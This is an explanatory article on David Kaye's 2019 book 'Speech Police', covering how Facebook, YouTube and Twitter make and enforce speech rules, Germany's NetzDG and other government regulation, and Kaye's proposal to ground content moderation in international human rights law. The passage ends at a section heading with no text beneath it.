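# David Kaye's "Speech Police: The Global Struggle to Govern the Internet" (2019)

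## The book, its author and the rise of platforms that write speech rules

*Speech Police: The Global Struggle to Govern the Internet* is a 144-page book by the American law professor David Kaye about who decides what people may say on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Columbia Global Reports, an imprint of Columbia University, published it in June 2019. Kaye objects that three American companies came to make those decisions for much of the world with hardly any public say. Governments have tried to take back some of that power, often clumsily in his view, and he proposes international human rights law as the standard for both companies and governments.

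Kaye watched this happen from an unusual position. His curriculum vitae lists ten years as a lawyer for the US State Department and then, from August 2014 to July 2020, service as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. Special Rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints, and Kaye's task was to monitor this one right worldwide. A Special Rapporteur cannot give orders. The work consists of writing letters to governments (hundreds a year in Kaye's time), visiting countries and reporting to the UN.

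Kaye's UN position gave him access to the companies. While preparing one of his reports, *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), he visited the headquarters of Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and GitHub and talked with staff at Microsoft, Yahoo and the messaging company Line. He also asked for written comments and received 21 from governments and 29 from others, including only one from a company. Companies were evidently more willing to talk than to comment in writing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called the report the first from the UN to focus on the regulation of what users post online. In the book, Kaye also describes closed-door negotiations at the European Commission, the EU's executive.

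A platform here means a service such as Facebook, YouTube or Twitter (now X) that carries what its users post. Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up, come down or reach fewer people, and enforcing those decisions. The speech rules that moderators apply rest on the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts on joining. Companies drafted those contracts to preserve their own discretion. Twitter's terms, as Kaye quoted them in 2018, allowed the company to suspend an account "at any time for any or no reason", which left users very little basis for contesting a suspension.

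### From blogs to feeds

*Speech Police* begins with Hossein Derakhshan, an Iranian blogger. According to Porchlight Books' review, he was prolific and widely read in 2008, when the government in Tehran charged him with spreading propaganda against the Islamic system, and he did not get out of prison until 2014. Before his imprisonment, readers followed links from one blog to another and ended up somewhere neither author had planned. By the time he was released, people were opening Twitter or Facebook on their phones and scrolling through what Derakhshan calls the Stream, posts that an algorithm had already picked for them.

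Kaye sees the concentration of online speech on a few platforms as a change in who can control it. On a web of separate sites, no one company's rules reach everybody, and a government that wants posts removed has to find the author or host of each one. Once most posts pass through a few companies, one change to a rule or ranking formula alters what billions of people see, and a government can get many posts removed by pressuring those companies. Kaye told the news site WhoWhatWhy in a 2019 interview that centralization had given companies tools to decide what is legitimate and governments tools to decide what they want to censor.

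Derakhshan's case fits this argument less neatly than its place at the front of the book suggests. Iran jailed him in the age of blogs, when it had no platform to pressure. The scattered web protected texts better than it protected writers. China also complicates the view that the early internet was beyond the reach of the state. Kaye recalls Bill Clinton's joke that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall, and, as Porchlight Books remarks, China has mostly managed it. But China's methods partly support Kaye's argument. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which Kaye described in the 2018 report, requires companies to monitor their own networks and report violations, and the authorities have reportedly fined the country's biggest platforms heavily for falling short. States could censor before social media feeds existed, but centralization made it easier.

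The companies began with modest rules and no plan to govern anything. In a June 2019 talk, transcribed in English as Carnegie Council's *La police de la parole* (2019), Kaye pointed out that Facebook was then only 15 years old and that Twitter and YouTube were younger still. Their first rules were about what one would expect from a few young men in a dorm room or a Silicon Valley office. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields a service from liability for what its users publish, and a European directive of 2000 gives a similar but more conditional protection to services that merely host content. The companies could therefore remove or leave up nearly anything they chose. Their rules multiplied as their users did, and Kaye dates the growth of real bureaucracies to the five to seven years before the book.

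In the book, Kaye calls the platforms "institutions of governance". He partly accepts the objection that users, unlike citizens, can leave by deleting an app. He told a Carnegie Council audience that Americans and Europeans can leave Facebook without much trouble because they have other platforms and an independent press. In Myanmar or the Philippines, Facebook may be people's only source of independent information, accurate or not. About 85% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States. This dependence is also why Kaye has little patience with the long dispute over whether platforms are publishers or conduits, which he described to WhoWhatWhy as almost theological. He prefers to start from a platform's effect on public life and work out from that what the public may demand of it. That seems right for Myanmar. In a country with a dozen competing outlets, the comparison with government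 is weaker, and presumably so are the demands that follow from it.

### How a platform makes a rule and enforces it

Kaye says that platforms have an organized process for making their moderation rules, although their decisions can look improvised from outside, as when a company deletes something, or refuses to, the morning after a scandal. He saw part of this process in 2018, when he observed a Facebook meeting that the company calls its "mini-legislative forum", where staff make and revise the rules. He said Facebook was the most bureaucratic of the three companies, but all of them did some version of this. Lawyers, public policy staff, product managers and senior executives typically help write the rules, and some companies also ask outside groups for advice.

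Porchlight Books' review describes Kaye's reaction to such a meeting at an unnamed company, presumably the same one. He was at least partly impressed by the young professionals in the room, who took the work seriously, ranged widely in their discussion, and generally asked the right questions. But he objected to the arrangement itself, in which they were legislating for billions of users who had no part in the process.

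The platforms' written standards in 2018 left a lot to interpretation. Twitter banned behavior that "incites fear about a protected group". Facebook separated direct attacks on people's protected characteristics from content that was merely distasteful or offensive. Kaye called such lines subjective and unstable, and two honest reviewers could easily classify the same post differently.

Suppose someone uploads a video of police beating a protester. The company can learn of it in two ways. The first is flagging, in which other users click a button to report the video. This gives users a crude role in enforcement, since they usually can't use the button to say that a video is horrible but should stay up. Organized groups also exploit flagging. Kaye warned in the WhoWhatWhy interview that a government can arrange a flood of flags against its critics so that the company sees what looks like a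 public outcry. Many companies give extra weight to flags from "trusted" flaggers, who are mostly experts and high-impact users but reportedly sometimes government agencies. The companies publish almost nothing about how they choose these flaggers.

Software can also find the video. The simplest tools are keyword filters and spam detectors. In hash matching, the company stores a digital fingerprint of each file it has banned and compares new uploads against the list. This works well for known images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them, but badly for "extremist" material, because the same clip may be a recruiting film on one account and a news report on another. Some tools scan files during upload, chiefly for copyright, so the company can remove a post before anyone sees it.

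Next the video usually goes to a human reviewer, one of many thousands of employees and contractors, who often has only minutes to decide. Policy staff and company lawyers at headquarters decide hard cases together. Besides deleting the video or keeping it up, they can hide it in one country, add an age limit or a warning, cut off its advertising income, or suspend the account that posted it.

Kaye found in 2018 that users often heard nothing after that, or received a stock notice with a generic reason. Outside copyright disputes, companies rarely let people appeal the removal of their posts, and Facebook and Instagram at that time took appeals only against account suspensions. Even a successful appeal can come too late. If our imaginary video goes back up three weeks after the protest, the protester has already lost the audience.

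Scale explains much of this. Kaye told the Carnegie Council that users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. YouTube would need 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day just to watch it all once, without discussing hard cases or hearing appeals. No company was going to do that, so some mixture of general rules, flags and software was unavoidable. But the companies chose to write vague rules and send uninformative notices, and fixing those would have cost much less than reviewing every video.

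### Syria, Myanmar and Kashmir

Kaye uses three cases, one for each company, to show how content moderation works far from California. In Syria, people filmed the war on their phones and posted the footage to YouTube. A 2011 video of the burned and mutilated body of 13-year-old Hamza al-Khatib caused outrage around the world. YouTube took it down and eventually restored it. According to Porchlight Books, removals of this kind have sped up since 2017, with little explanation, and rights groups that collect such footage as evidence of war crimes often find it already gone and have no good way to get it back.

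Even a careful reviewer may remove evidence of a killing, because a fighter boasting of it and a witness denouncing it may post exactly the same images. A rule about what a video shows will treat both posts alike. They differ only in purpose, which is hard to judge for a reviewer who has a few minutes and doesn't know Arabic. Wrongly deleting a video can also be worse than wrongly leaving one up, because a company can remove a gruesome video later, but if it deletes the only copy of a piece of evidence, it may help a murderer.

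In Myanmar, Facebook did little while people used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and to incite violence against them. In the 2018 report, Kaye also cited press reports that Facebook had suppressed Rohingya posts about ethnic cleansing. If both are true, the company was leaving up incitement while taking down the victims' testimony, and a general instruction to be stricter or more lenient would have fixed one problem by worsening the other. Facebook lacked local knowledge, and Kaye doubts that hiring people who read Burmese is enough, because moderators also have to understand the politics.

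In Kashmir, the region that India and Pakistan dispute, Twitter deleted the tweets and suspended the accounts of users who criticized the government or described threats they had received from it. Twitter gave them no reason and nowhere to complain. Merely mentioning the political situation seemed to be enough, but the evidence doesn't establish the cause. It might have been a government demand, coordinated flagging, a crude filter or an actual policy, and each would call for a different remedy. Kaye's point is that the users could not tell which it was. Readers of the book can't tell either, which makes Kashmir the weakest of the three cases as proof of what Twitter was doing.

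According to the review, all three places lack any local voice, and the danger is "digital colonialism". Kaye contrasts them with the European Union, where a citizen can at least take a platform to court.

### Automated moderation

Companies responded to the problem of volume by letting software do more of the work. Governments liked the idea too, and in March 2018 the European Commission recommended that platforms use automatic filters against terrorist content. In the book, Kaye is wary of these systems and objects that the public can neither see them nor hold them to account. He had set out his reasons a year earlier in a second UN report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), on artificial intelligence.

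Kaye wrote in 2018 that algorithms could not weigh cultural context, detect irony or do the critical analysis needed to recognize hate speech. They also picked up prejudice from their training data. Instagram's comment filter, DeepText, treated the word "Mexican" as a slur because it so often appeared near "illegal" in that data. Wrongly deleting a post has almost no consequences for a company, but leaving up a bad one can lead to a scandal or, under laws such as Germany's NetzDG, a fine. Systems that companies tune under these incentives tend to delete too much, and Kaye expected most of the wrongful deletions to affect vulnerable groups.

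The companies replied that no human workforce could keep up, and some claimed that their software was already more accurate than people. Outsiders could not check this, and Kaye noted that they did not know how often the systems acted without human review. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, quotes Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling Congress in March 2021 that AI did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals. That figure shows how heavily Facebook relied on software, but not how many of the removals were correct. It would rise if a filter started deleting twice as many innocent jokes. In 2018, Kaye had asked for more useful figures, including how often human moderators approve what the software suggests, how often users contest a removal, and how often they win.

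The doubts about software's ability are now the most dated. Large language models can now often tell a slur from a quotation of one, or satire from the thing it mocks, so it would be wrong today to say flatly that software cannot read context or irony. Only testing can show how well a given platform's system does this, in Burmese as well as in English. Kaye's point about incentives holds however much the software improves, because a more capable system will still delete too much if its owner sets the threshold for removal too low.

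Better software also doesn't settle what the rule should be. Kaye told WhoWhatWhy that someone still has to say where hate speech ends and reporting on hate speech begins. He conflated two tasks. One is recognizing a news report, which machines have been learning to do. The other is deciding whether a news report may show a massacre, and how much of it, which is a judgment about values. A company that uses a machine to sort posts has already made that judgment, usually in private.

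Kaye also worried that people mostly do not know when an algorithm has made a decision about them, so they cannot object to it. Adding a human reviewer helps less than one might hope because, he observed, people tend to assume that a machine's decision is objective and defer to it. Some companies had begun to automate complaint handling too, so a user who appealed one program's decision got an answer from another. Kaye wanted companies to tell users when software had made or suggested a decision, explain the logic behind it, and have a person review the appeal.

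## Government pressure on platforms, from Germany in 2015 to Singapore in 2019

Germany is Kaye's main example of a government that tried to take back power from the platforms. He thinks the attempt in part gave them more power, and that less democratic governments found the German approach convenient.

### Germany moves from a voluntary code to a law

In 2015 Germany took in about a million refugees and other migrants, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. Far-right groups used Facebook, and to a lesser extent YouTube and Twitter, to incite hatred against them, and arsonists firebombed refugee centers. Kaye told the Carnegie Council that Germans wrote to their justice minister, Heiko Maas, asking why Facebook would delete a picture of a female nipple but not incitement to hatred, which is a crime in Germany. Maas complained to Facebook that it wasn't even enforcing its own hate speech rules.

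Maas then brought the big platforms together in a task force, which produced a voluntary code at the end of 2015. The companies promised easier reporting tools and the removal of most illegal posts within 24 hours of a report. To test this, the youth protection organization Jugendschutz.net reported about 200 illegal posts to each platform. *Germany's NetzDG*, a study by Echikson and Knodt (2018) for the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Maas concluded that voluntary rules had failed. Opponents questioned the test, and even if its results were accurate, the code had failed at Facebook and Twitter but worked fairly well at YouTube.

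The German government introduced its bill, NetzDG, in March 2017, and parliament passed it within five months. On June 1, Kaye sent the government a letter with seven objections. He concluded that human rights law does not allow a state to make companies liable for other people's posts without judicial oversight, in a passage quoted in ITI Germany's *Germany receives letter from UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression* (2017).

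In his talk, Kaye described fines of up to €50 million "per example", which makes the law sound harsher than it was. The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) covered for-profit social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, and exempted journalism and private messaging. It regulated how companies handled complaints about some twenty existing crimes, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation, without banning any new speech.

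After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content and, as a rule, seven days for other unlawful content. It could take longer if the content's legality depended on disputed facts, or hand the decision to a recognized self-regulation body. It had to explain its decision to both the complainant and the author, and keep deleted posts for ten weeks as evidence. Any platform that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months.

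The act set the top fine at €5 million, but a cross-reference to Germany's general law on regulatory offenses raised that to €50 million for companies, the figure the Library of Congress (2017) gives. The fines were for procedural failures, such as having no working complaint system, and a single wrong decision about a post did not trigger them. To fine a company for leaving up illegal posts, the authorities first needed a court ruling that the posts were illegal. The act contained no fine for deleting a lawful post.

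The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of this law in February 2024. That May, Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), published the repeal of the complaint and reporting rules. Little remained beyond a duty for some networks to name a person in Germany who can receive legal papers. In the press release *Mixed feelings* (2024), HateAid, a German group that campaigns against online hate, welcomed protection for users in countries that had lacked such rules but warned of setbacks for Germans.

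### Did the law strengthen the platforms?

Kaye gives two reasons why a law meant to restrain Facebook could make it more powerful. First, NetzDG left the company to decide whether a post is illegal. Kaye used the example of Holocaust denial in a July 2019 talk reported by Index on Censorship, a British free speech organization. Germany bans Holocaust denial, but Facebook ends up deciding which posts count as denial. Second, such a law requires lawyers and moderators that Facebook and Google can afford but a start-up may not. EDRi (2017), an association of European digital rights groups, had warned that rules written with only Facebook and Google in mind would leave no other companies on the internet.

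Maas replied that free expression ends "where criminal law starts". He argued that the posts were already illegal and that he was only making companies deal with complaints about them. The government added that the final law was milder than the draft Kaye had criticized. Parliament had dropped a duty to stop people from re-uploading deleted posts and made clear that only systematic failures would lead to fines. Some of the law's supporters thought it too weak. The Central Council of Jews in Germany wanted it to cover small platforms too, and a gay and lesbian federation thought 24 hours was much too long for obviously illegal posts.

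Critics mainly feared that platforms would delete anything doubtful to be safe. Events seemed to prove them right on the law's first day, January 1, 2018, when Twitter and Facebook removed an anti-Muslim post by the far-right politician Beatrix von Storch. Twitter then suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking the post. But Echikson and Knodt found no further press reports of dubious removals that year, and the companies rejected most complaints, according to their first reports.

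| Platform, January to June 2018 | Posts reported under NetzDG | Share removed or blocked | Staff handling complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21.2% | 65 |
| YouTube | more than 200,000 | 27.1% | about 100 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 10.8% | 50 |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 26.4% | 4 |

These figures count against the prediction that platforms would delete whatever people reported. They don't show how many deletions were mistakes, because nobody outside the companies checked the deleted posts against German law. Even if Twitter deleted only 11% of the reported posts, half of those deletions could have been mistakes. The journal article *Reading between the lines and the numbers* argues that the first reports contain too little information to be a basis for developing the law.

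Facebook's figure is especially hard to interpret. Users had to click through its help pages to find the NetzDG form, which probably explains why it received so few complaints. Facebook also checked each reported post against its own rules first. If the post broke them, the company deleted it worldwide and left it out of the NetzDG count. In those six months Facebook blocked 74 posts in Germany as incitement to hatred under the law, and removed about six million worldwide under its own hate speech rules. If fear of fines made its moderators stricter, most of the effect would be in the second number, but no one could separate it from the effects of everything else Facebook was doing. Twitter likewise suspended *Titanic* under its own rules, not German law.

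Later evidence has the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a study in which only a small share of the removed comments were illegal. But platforms ban plenty of lawful speech everywhere, so this doesn't show that NetzDG was the cause. It seems neither proven nor ruled out that the law led to excessive removal. Echikson and Knodt, who took a position between the law's critics and its supporters, had backing from the Counter Extremism Project, a group that wants platforms to remove more. Even so, they weren't sure that the law had reduced hate speech. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* suggests that it might not have because recommendation algorithms also promote hateful material, and faster deletion doesn't change how they work.

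Kaye's point about who decides doesn't depend on the number of mistakes, but he overstated it when he told the Carnegie Council that "there are no courts" in the process, because German users were already suing Facebook over deleted posts. In August and September 2018, courts in Munich and Offenburg held that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while courts in Dresden and Frankfurt let it enforce its own stricter rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later allowed Facebook to remove legal speech under its terms of service if it gives users safeguards such as an appeal. Still, a few lawsuits are a weak check on the handling of hundreds of thousands of complaints. The law's alternative to a company decision was review by the self-regulation body's panels of three lawyers, but the body expected only five to ten cases a month.

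The evidence on cost is thinner. Change.org, a petition site with more than five million German users and revenue of about half a million euros, spent roughly €5,000 and 30 working days on setting up its system. That was manageable, but the site received fewer complaints in six months than Twitter did in a typical day. A young company with Twitter's volume of complaints but without its money would have had a much harder time. TikTok has since become one of Europe's biggest platforms, so newcomers could still enter the market, but its owner is very rich, which is more or less what Kaye would have predicted of a successful newcomer.

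The authorities eventually used the law against a company other than the usual three. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) records that they fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million in 2022 because it had no proper reporting channel and no legal agent in Germany. Punishing these procedural failures doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is legal. This part of NetzDG therefore looks easier to defend against Kaye's criticism than the deadlines do, and Kaye himself approved of the law's reporting duties.

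### The EU code, police referrals and the right to be forgotten

The European Commission at first preferred persuasion. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft signed its code of conduct on hate speech in May 2016, promising to review most reports within 24 hours. The Commission then had outside organizations report posts and counted how many the companies removed. In Germany, the share removed rose from 52% in December 2016 to 100% a year later.

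The 100% rate is weak evidence that voluntary rules work, because it covers little more than 200 posts and NetzDG was already law by then. Like the NetzDG figures, it also doesn't show how many deletions were mistakes. According to a reader's summary on Goodreads, Kaye thinks the code mostly restated what the companies were already doing. He takes up the criticism that it provided no independent arbiter, so users had no remedy when their lawful posts were removed.

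Police referrals involve a state even less directly in the removals it wants. An internet referral unit is a team of police or security officials who look for objectionable posts and report them to the platform, usually as violations of its terms of service. If the platform deletes a post, the deletion counts as a private company applying its own contract. The person who wrote the post usually never learns that the police were involved, and no judge reviews the case.

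Kaye objects that terms of service forbid much that governments cannot, so a state that uses them can suppress lawful speech. He told the Index on Censorship audience that this is "itself a kind of government censorship". He wants officials to go through the courts and publish their demands.

Israel's unit sent platforms 19,606 reports in 2019, each of which could list tens or even hundreds of posts, according to *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable?* (Keller, 2022). A low estimate is 196,000 posts, of which the platforms refused to remove about a tenth. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argues that the platforms would probably not have refused if they had thought those posts were illegal. Israel's Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a challenge to the unit, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that it had suppressed any particular lawful post. They had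 little chance of doing so, because neither the platforms nor the unit told the people affected.

The argument for referral units is that they act quickly. Some of the posts may incite killings, and no court system could review hundreds of thousands of them a year. Keller takes this argument seriously and doesn't claim to have a solution. But while the need for speed is a reason to act before a judge has ruled, it doesn't explain why the person who wrote a post should never find out. The European Parliament refused to include referrals in the EU's regulation on terrorist content.

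Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court, people in Europe have been able to use the "right to be forgotten" to ask a search engine to stop showing a link in results for their name if it intrudes on their privacy. The page stays online. Google has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page, the same kind of delegation to a company that Kaye dislikes in NetzDG. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said only that Europe's focus on privacy, including this right, has real consequences for free expression and for what researchers can learn about the platforms.

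### Hearings in Washington and the Christchurch attack

Kaye criticizes European policy but calls the European debate rich and legitimate, and he saw nothing comparable in Washington. In the book, he describes a July 2018 House Judiciary Committee hearing with platform representatives. According to the Goodreads summary, he judged that the hearing fell short of an honest investigation and kept to narrow partisan questions. He said in 2019 that American legislators had not shown themselves to be serious.

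The First Amendment is part of the explanation, along with partisanship. It protects most hate speech, so Congress could not have copied NetzDG even if it had wanted to. In 2019 Washington was more interested in breaking up Facebook. Kaye doubted this would help, because Instagram and WhatsApp would still be huge forums that someone had to moderate, even under separate owners. He also worried that an independent WhatsApp might start charging poor people abroad who depend on it.

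After Kaye's June 2019 talk, New Zealand's ambassador to the UN asked him about Christchurch, where a gunman had attacked Muslim worshipers that March and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Kaye said such footage should not be on the platform. He then considered a rule that would delay every live stream by an hour so that moderators could check it first. Security forces in Sudan had just killed protesters, probably more than a hundred. Live video might have let other governments put pressure on Sudan's during the killings, and an hour's delay would have removed that chance.

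Kaye didn't say which consideration should win, and he wasn't sure an hour would be long enough. He wanted the public to make the choice openly, so he welcomed the Christchurch Call, an agreement between New Zealand and other governments on violent extremism online. It treated the problem as a public one and did not leave it to the companies alone.

### False news, Kenya and Singapore

Disinformation is harder to regulate than incitement, because most false statements are not crimes and someone first has to establish that they are false. Kaye quotes Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who wanted neither a Ministry of Truth nor Mark Zuckerberg as the designer of people's reality. A government that can rule on truth can silence its critics, while a company with that power is not accountable to voters.

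Kaye therefore prefers measures that don't require anyone to judge every claim. Platforms can look for networks of automated accounts that amplify a story, show users where the story came from, and work with fact-checkers. He and two colleagues also issued a joint declaration calling on politicians to tell the truth. Much disinformation does come from political leaders, so the appeal is less naive than it sounds. In 2019 a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, circulated on Facebook. Better moderation at Facebook would not have kept the video off television, and Kaye recalled Facebook saying that it went viral only after Fox News and President Trump had picked it up.

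Kenya and Singapore passed laws to punish falsehood. The same Goodreads reader reports Kaye's view that such laws protect governments and politicians more often than they serve citizens. For Singapore, this was a prediction, because its parliament had passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act only in May 2019, a month before the book came out. The act made spreading certain falsehoods a crime and let any minister order a correction. People who disagree with an order can go to court, but only after asking the minister to reconsider.

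The law's first uses supported Kaye's view. In November 2019 the government ordered Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician, to correct a Facebook post about state-linked investment companies. A few days later it made Facebook attach a notice to a post by a critic living in Australia who had refused to correct it himself. In December the opposition Singapore Democratic Party received orders over its statements about employment, and lost its first challenge in court. Ministers have also used the law against false rumors about COVID-19, where the public interest is easier to see. A correction order usually leaves the original post up with the government's reply attached, which is milder than the deletions NetzDG required. But NetzDG kept ministers out of decisions about individual posts.

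*Law requiring social media companies to remove illegal content violates free speech*, a Human Rights Watch text reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, named Russia, Singapore and the Philippines as countries that had cited NetzDG as a positive example. Kaye criticizes democracies for giving such governments cover by talking about the internet mainly as a danger. He doesn't claim that Germany caused their laws, and said that Russia and Singapore would probably have restricted speech anyway. The citations show that NetzDG was useful as an excuse, but it is much harder to know whether any of the three would have passed a milder law without it.

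## What Kaye proposed, and the objections to it

Kaye distrusted both the companies' rules and the governments' laws, so he needed a standard that neither had written to suit itself. In his 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he had already argued that platforms should moderate posts under the international law that protects free expression. Most of the book's proposals come from that report.

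### Article 19 and the three-part test

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and to exchange information through any medium and across borders. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the same right a treaty obligation, and 170 states had ratified the Covenant by 2018. That article also sets the conditions for limiting the right, known as the three-part test.

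A state that wants to restrict speech must meet all three conditions. It must set out the restriction in a public law precise enough for people to know what they may not say. The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals, so a state cannot restrict speech just to spare a minister embarrassment. The state must also show that the restriction is likely to work and that no milder measure would be enough. Article 20 of the Covenant obliges states to prohibit national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but even those prohibitions must meet the three conditions.

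Human rights treaties don't bind Facebook, because only states sign them. Kaye therefore relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Under these principles, a company should avoid harming people's rights, study in advance how its products and policies may affect them, consult the people concerned and offer a remedy when something goes wrong. The principles are not binding either, but Kaye argues that companies should follow them because their platforms play an enormous role in public life. In 2018 few companies did, and most of those thought about human rights only when a government made a demand.

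### What Kaye wanted platforms to change

Kaye told the Carnegie Council that companies should "junk" their terms of service on content and base new ones on human rights law. The book calls for making that law "the explicit standard underlying their content moderation", in a passage quoted by Porchlight Books. A company would need to meet the three-part test by having a published rule, an acceptable reason and an explanation of why a warning or an age limit would not have been enough. Kaye allows some differences between platforms, since what counts as proportionate can depend on a platform's size and purpose. For example, a knitting forum could presumably still exclude arguments about elections.

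He also thought the change would help companies resist governments. A company that cites its terms of service to refuse a removal demand is defending a business policy, whereas citing Article 19 reminds the government of an obligation it has probably accepted. Kaye expected this to create some friction, which he thought could slow censorship down, but he didn't expect Turkey to apologize and withdraw its demands. The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) gives an example in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*. In 2020 Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group with a million members that criticized the king. Facebook invoked human rights law and said it would challenge the order, which is the sort of friction Kaye had in mind, but it still blocked the group.

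Kaye also proposed moving decisions closer to the people they affect. He wanted cultural and linguistic experts involved in every market, more varied leadership at headquarters, and consultation that changes the rules. Indigenous groups from different regions, for example, could help a company tell when nudity in a picture has cultural or artistic meaning. These changes would give more people outside California a say in how the platforms interpret their rules, but they would not shrink the platforms or bring back the scattered web of Derakhshan's blogs.

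Local decision-making has its own risk, because a government can more easily threaten employees who live in its country. In his 2018 report, Kaye partly addresses this by recommending that a company's top leadership publicly instruct local subsidiaries to resolve legal ambiguities in favor of free expression. That seems sensible, though it gives some of the authority back to executives in California.

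Kaye doubted that breaking up the companies would achieve the same thing. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, had called for a breakup. Kaye took no position on it as competition policy, but said that even its most thoughtful supporters admitted it would not settle questions about content. He proposed that the companies follow the rule "You built it, you own it." Facebook had built public forums all over the world, and he feared that American legislators might damage them while fixing a problem at home.

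Kaye also wanted the companies to make rules in the open. They would ask for public comment, study how a new rule would affect people before introducing it, and explain how they arrived at it. They would then build up platform case law, a published collection of decisions with reasons. Users could learn much more about where a company draws the line from fifty decided examples than from a rule against "hateful" posts. Kaye wanted the collection to cover representative cases, and didn't expect the companies to write up every deletion as a court would. He also wanted better figures on enforcement and more access for outside researchers.

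Finally, Kaye argued that someone other than the company should hear complaints. He favored a "social media council" modeled on press councils, which handle complaints against newspapers in many countries. It would hear some users' appeals, collect public views on recurring problems and contribute to the case law. If the whole industry shared a council, small companies would not each have to pay for their own. In *A New Constitution for Content Moderation* (2019), an essay published the same month as the book, Kaye also noted Facebook's plan for an Oversight Board, but that board would serve only Facebook.

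### What he wanted from governments

Kaye wanted governments to regulate how platforms make and enforce decisions, and to leave the legality of particular posts to judges. A state could require companies to disclose their practices and to give users a remedy. If it wanted a post removed, it would have to go through a court and publish the request, as Kaye also asked of police referral units. He thought a state should not make platforms filter uploads, threaten them with heavy fines, or let a government agency or the company decide what is lawful.

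These proposals leave the companies with more power than Kaye's complaints about them would suggest. Courts would decide what the state may remove, but platforms would go on deleting millions of posts under their own rules. Those rules would be based on human rights law, which no court could enforce directly against the companies. Whether the proposals work therefore depends largely on whether the three-part test limits what a company can do.

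### The test applied to the Pelosi video

In May 2019, a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi made her speech sound slurred, and Facebook refused to take it down. The case is useful for testing Kaye's proposals, but it came too late for the book, so the application that follows is an illustration, not Kaye's verdict.

To delete the video, Facebook would have needed a published rule that users could understand beforehand. WhoWhatWhy remarked at the time that the public had no idea what the companies' rules were, so a deletion might well have failed this requirement. Facebook could have written a clearer rule, but a ban on all altered video would catch satire and many harmless jokes. A narrower ban could cover edits that viewers are unlikely to notice and that misrepresent how a real person spoke or acted.

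Facebook would then have needed a legitimate aim, such as protecting Pelosi's reputation or, arguably, people's right to take part in public affairs. Stopping falsehood for its own sake would not qualify. Pelosi was also one of the most powerful politicians in the United States, and Article 19 would be worth little if it did not protect ridicule of powerful people.

Deletion is hardest to justify under the necessity requirement. Facebook could attach a prominent notice saying that someone had altered the video, warn people who were about to share it, or stop recommending it. Showing the video to fewer people is also a restriction that needs justification, but it is milder than deletion. If any of these measures would have kept most viewers from being fooled, deleting the video was unnecessary. Outsiders could not easily tell whether they would have because, as Kaye complained, Facebook resisted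 giving researchers access to its platform.

The test seems to favor a label. But a company lawyer who believed that viewers ignore labels could apply the same test and delete the video. The test would make the lawyer state that belief openly, so others could challenge it.

### What case law would have changed for Steven Crowder

On May 30, 2019, the Vox journalist Carlos Maza tweeted a compilation of videos in which the conservative YouTuber Steven Crowder repeatedly attacked Maza's ethnicity and sexual orientation. The Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, used YouTube's response to try out Kaye's proposals. Five days after the tweet, YouTube told Maza that the words were hurtful but broke no rule, because Crowder was debating Maza's opinions. After a day of criticism, it cut off Crowder's advertising income. It then said he could get the income back by removing a link to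 his T-shirts, some of which carried an anti-gay slur. After more criticism, it said he would have to do more.

On the day YouTube cut off Crowder's income, it also announced new rules against videos that present one group as superior to another. While enforcing them, it mistakenly took advertising income away from a journalist who documented far-right rallies and a teacher who posted history videos. Crowder and his supporters blamed Maza for the new rules and harassed him more.

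With platform case law, YouTube would have finished its review before announcing anything, then published one decision with its reasons. It would have had to explain how it distinguished debate from harassment, since its written guidelines banned harassment and contained no exception for debate. It could also have explained whether it judges insults in each video separately or as part of a campaign, which was central to Maza's complaint. Published decisions about other YouTubers would have given both men some idea of what to expect, and made it more embarrassing for YouTube to change its mind overnight.

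The Dangerous Speech Project thinks it highly unlikely that YouTube wrote the superiority rules in response to Maza, but nobody outside the company could prove it. If YouTube had made its rules openly and announced months earlier that it was considering these, Crowder would have found it harder to blame Maza for them.

Case law would not necessarily have protected Maza, because YouTube could have published consistent decisions that allowed this sort of abuse in political commentary. The Dangerous Speech Project accepts that people would still disagree about what belongs online. It is not a neutral judge of Kaye's ideas, because its executive director, Susan Benesch, also wants platforms to comply with human rights law. Still, YouTube contradicted itself in public, and one reasoned decision would clearly have been better.

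### Is human rights law too vague to constrain a platform?

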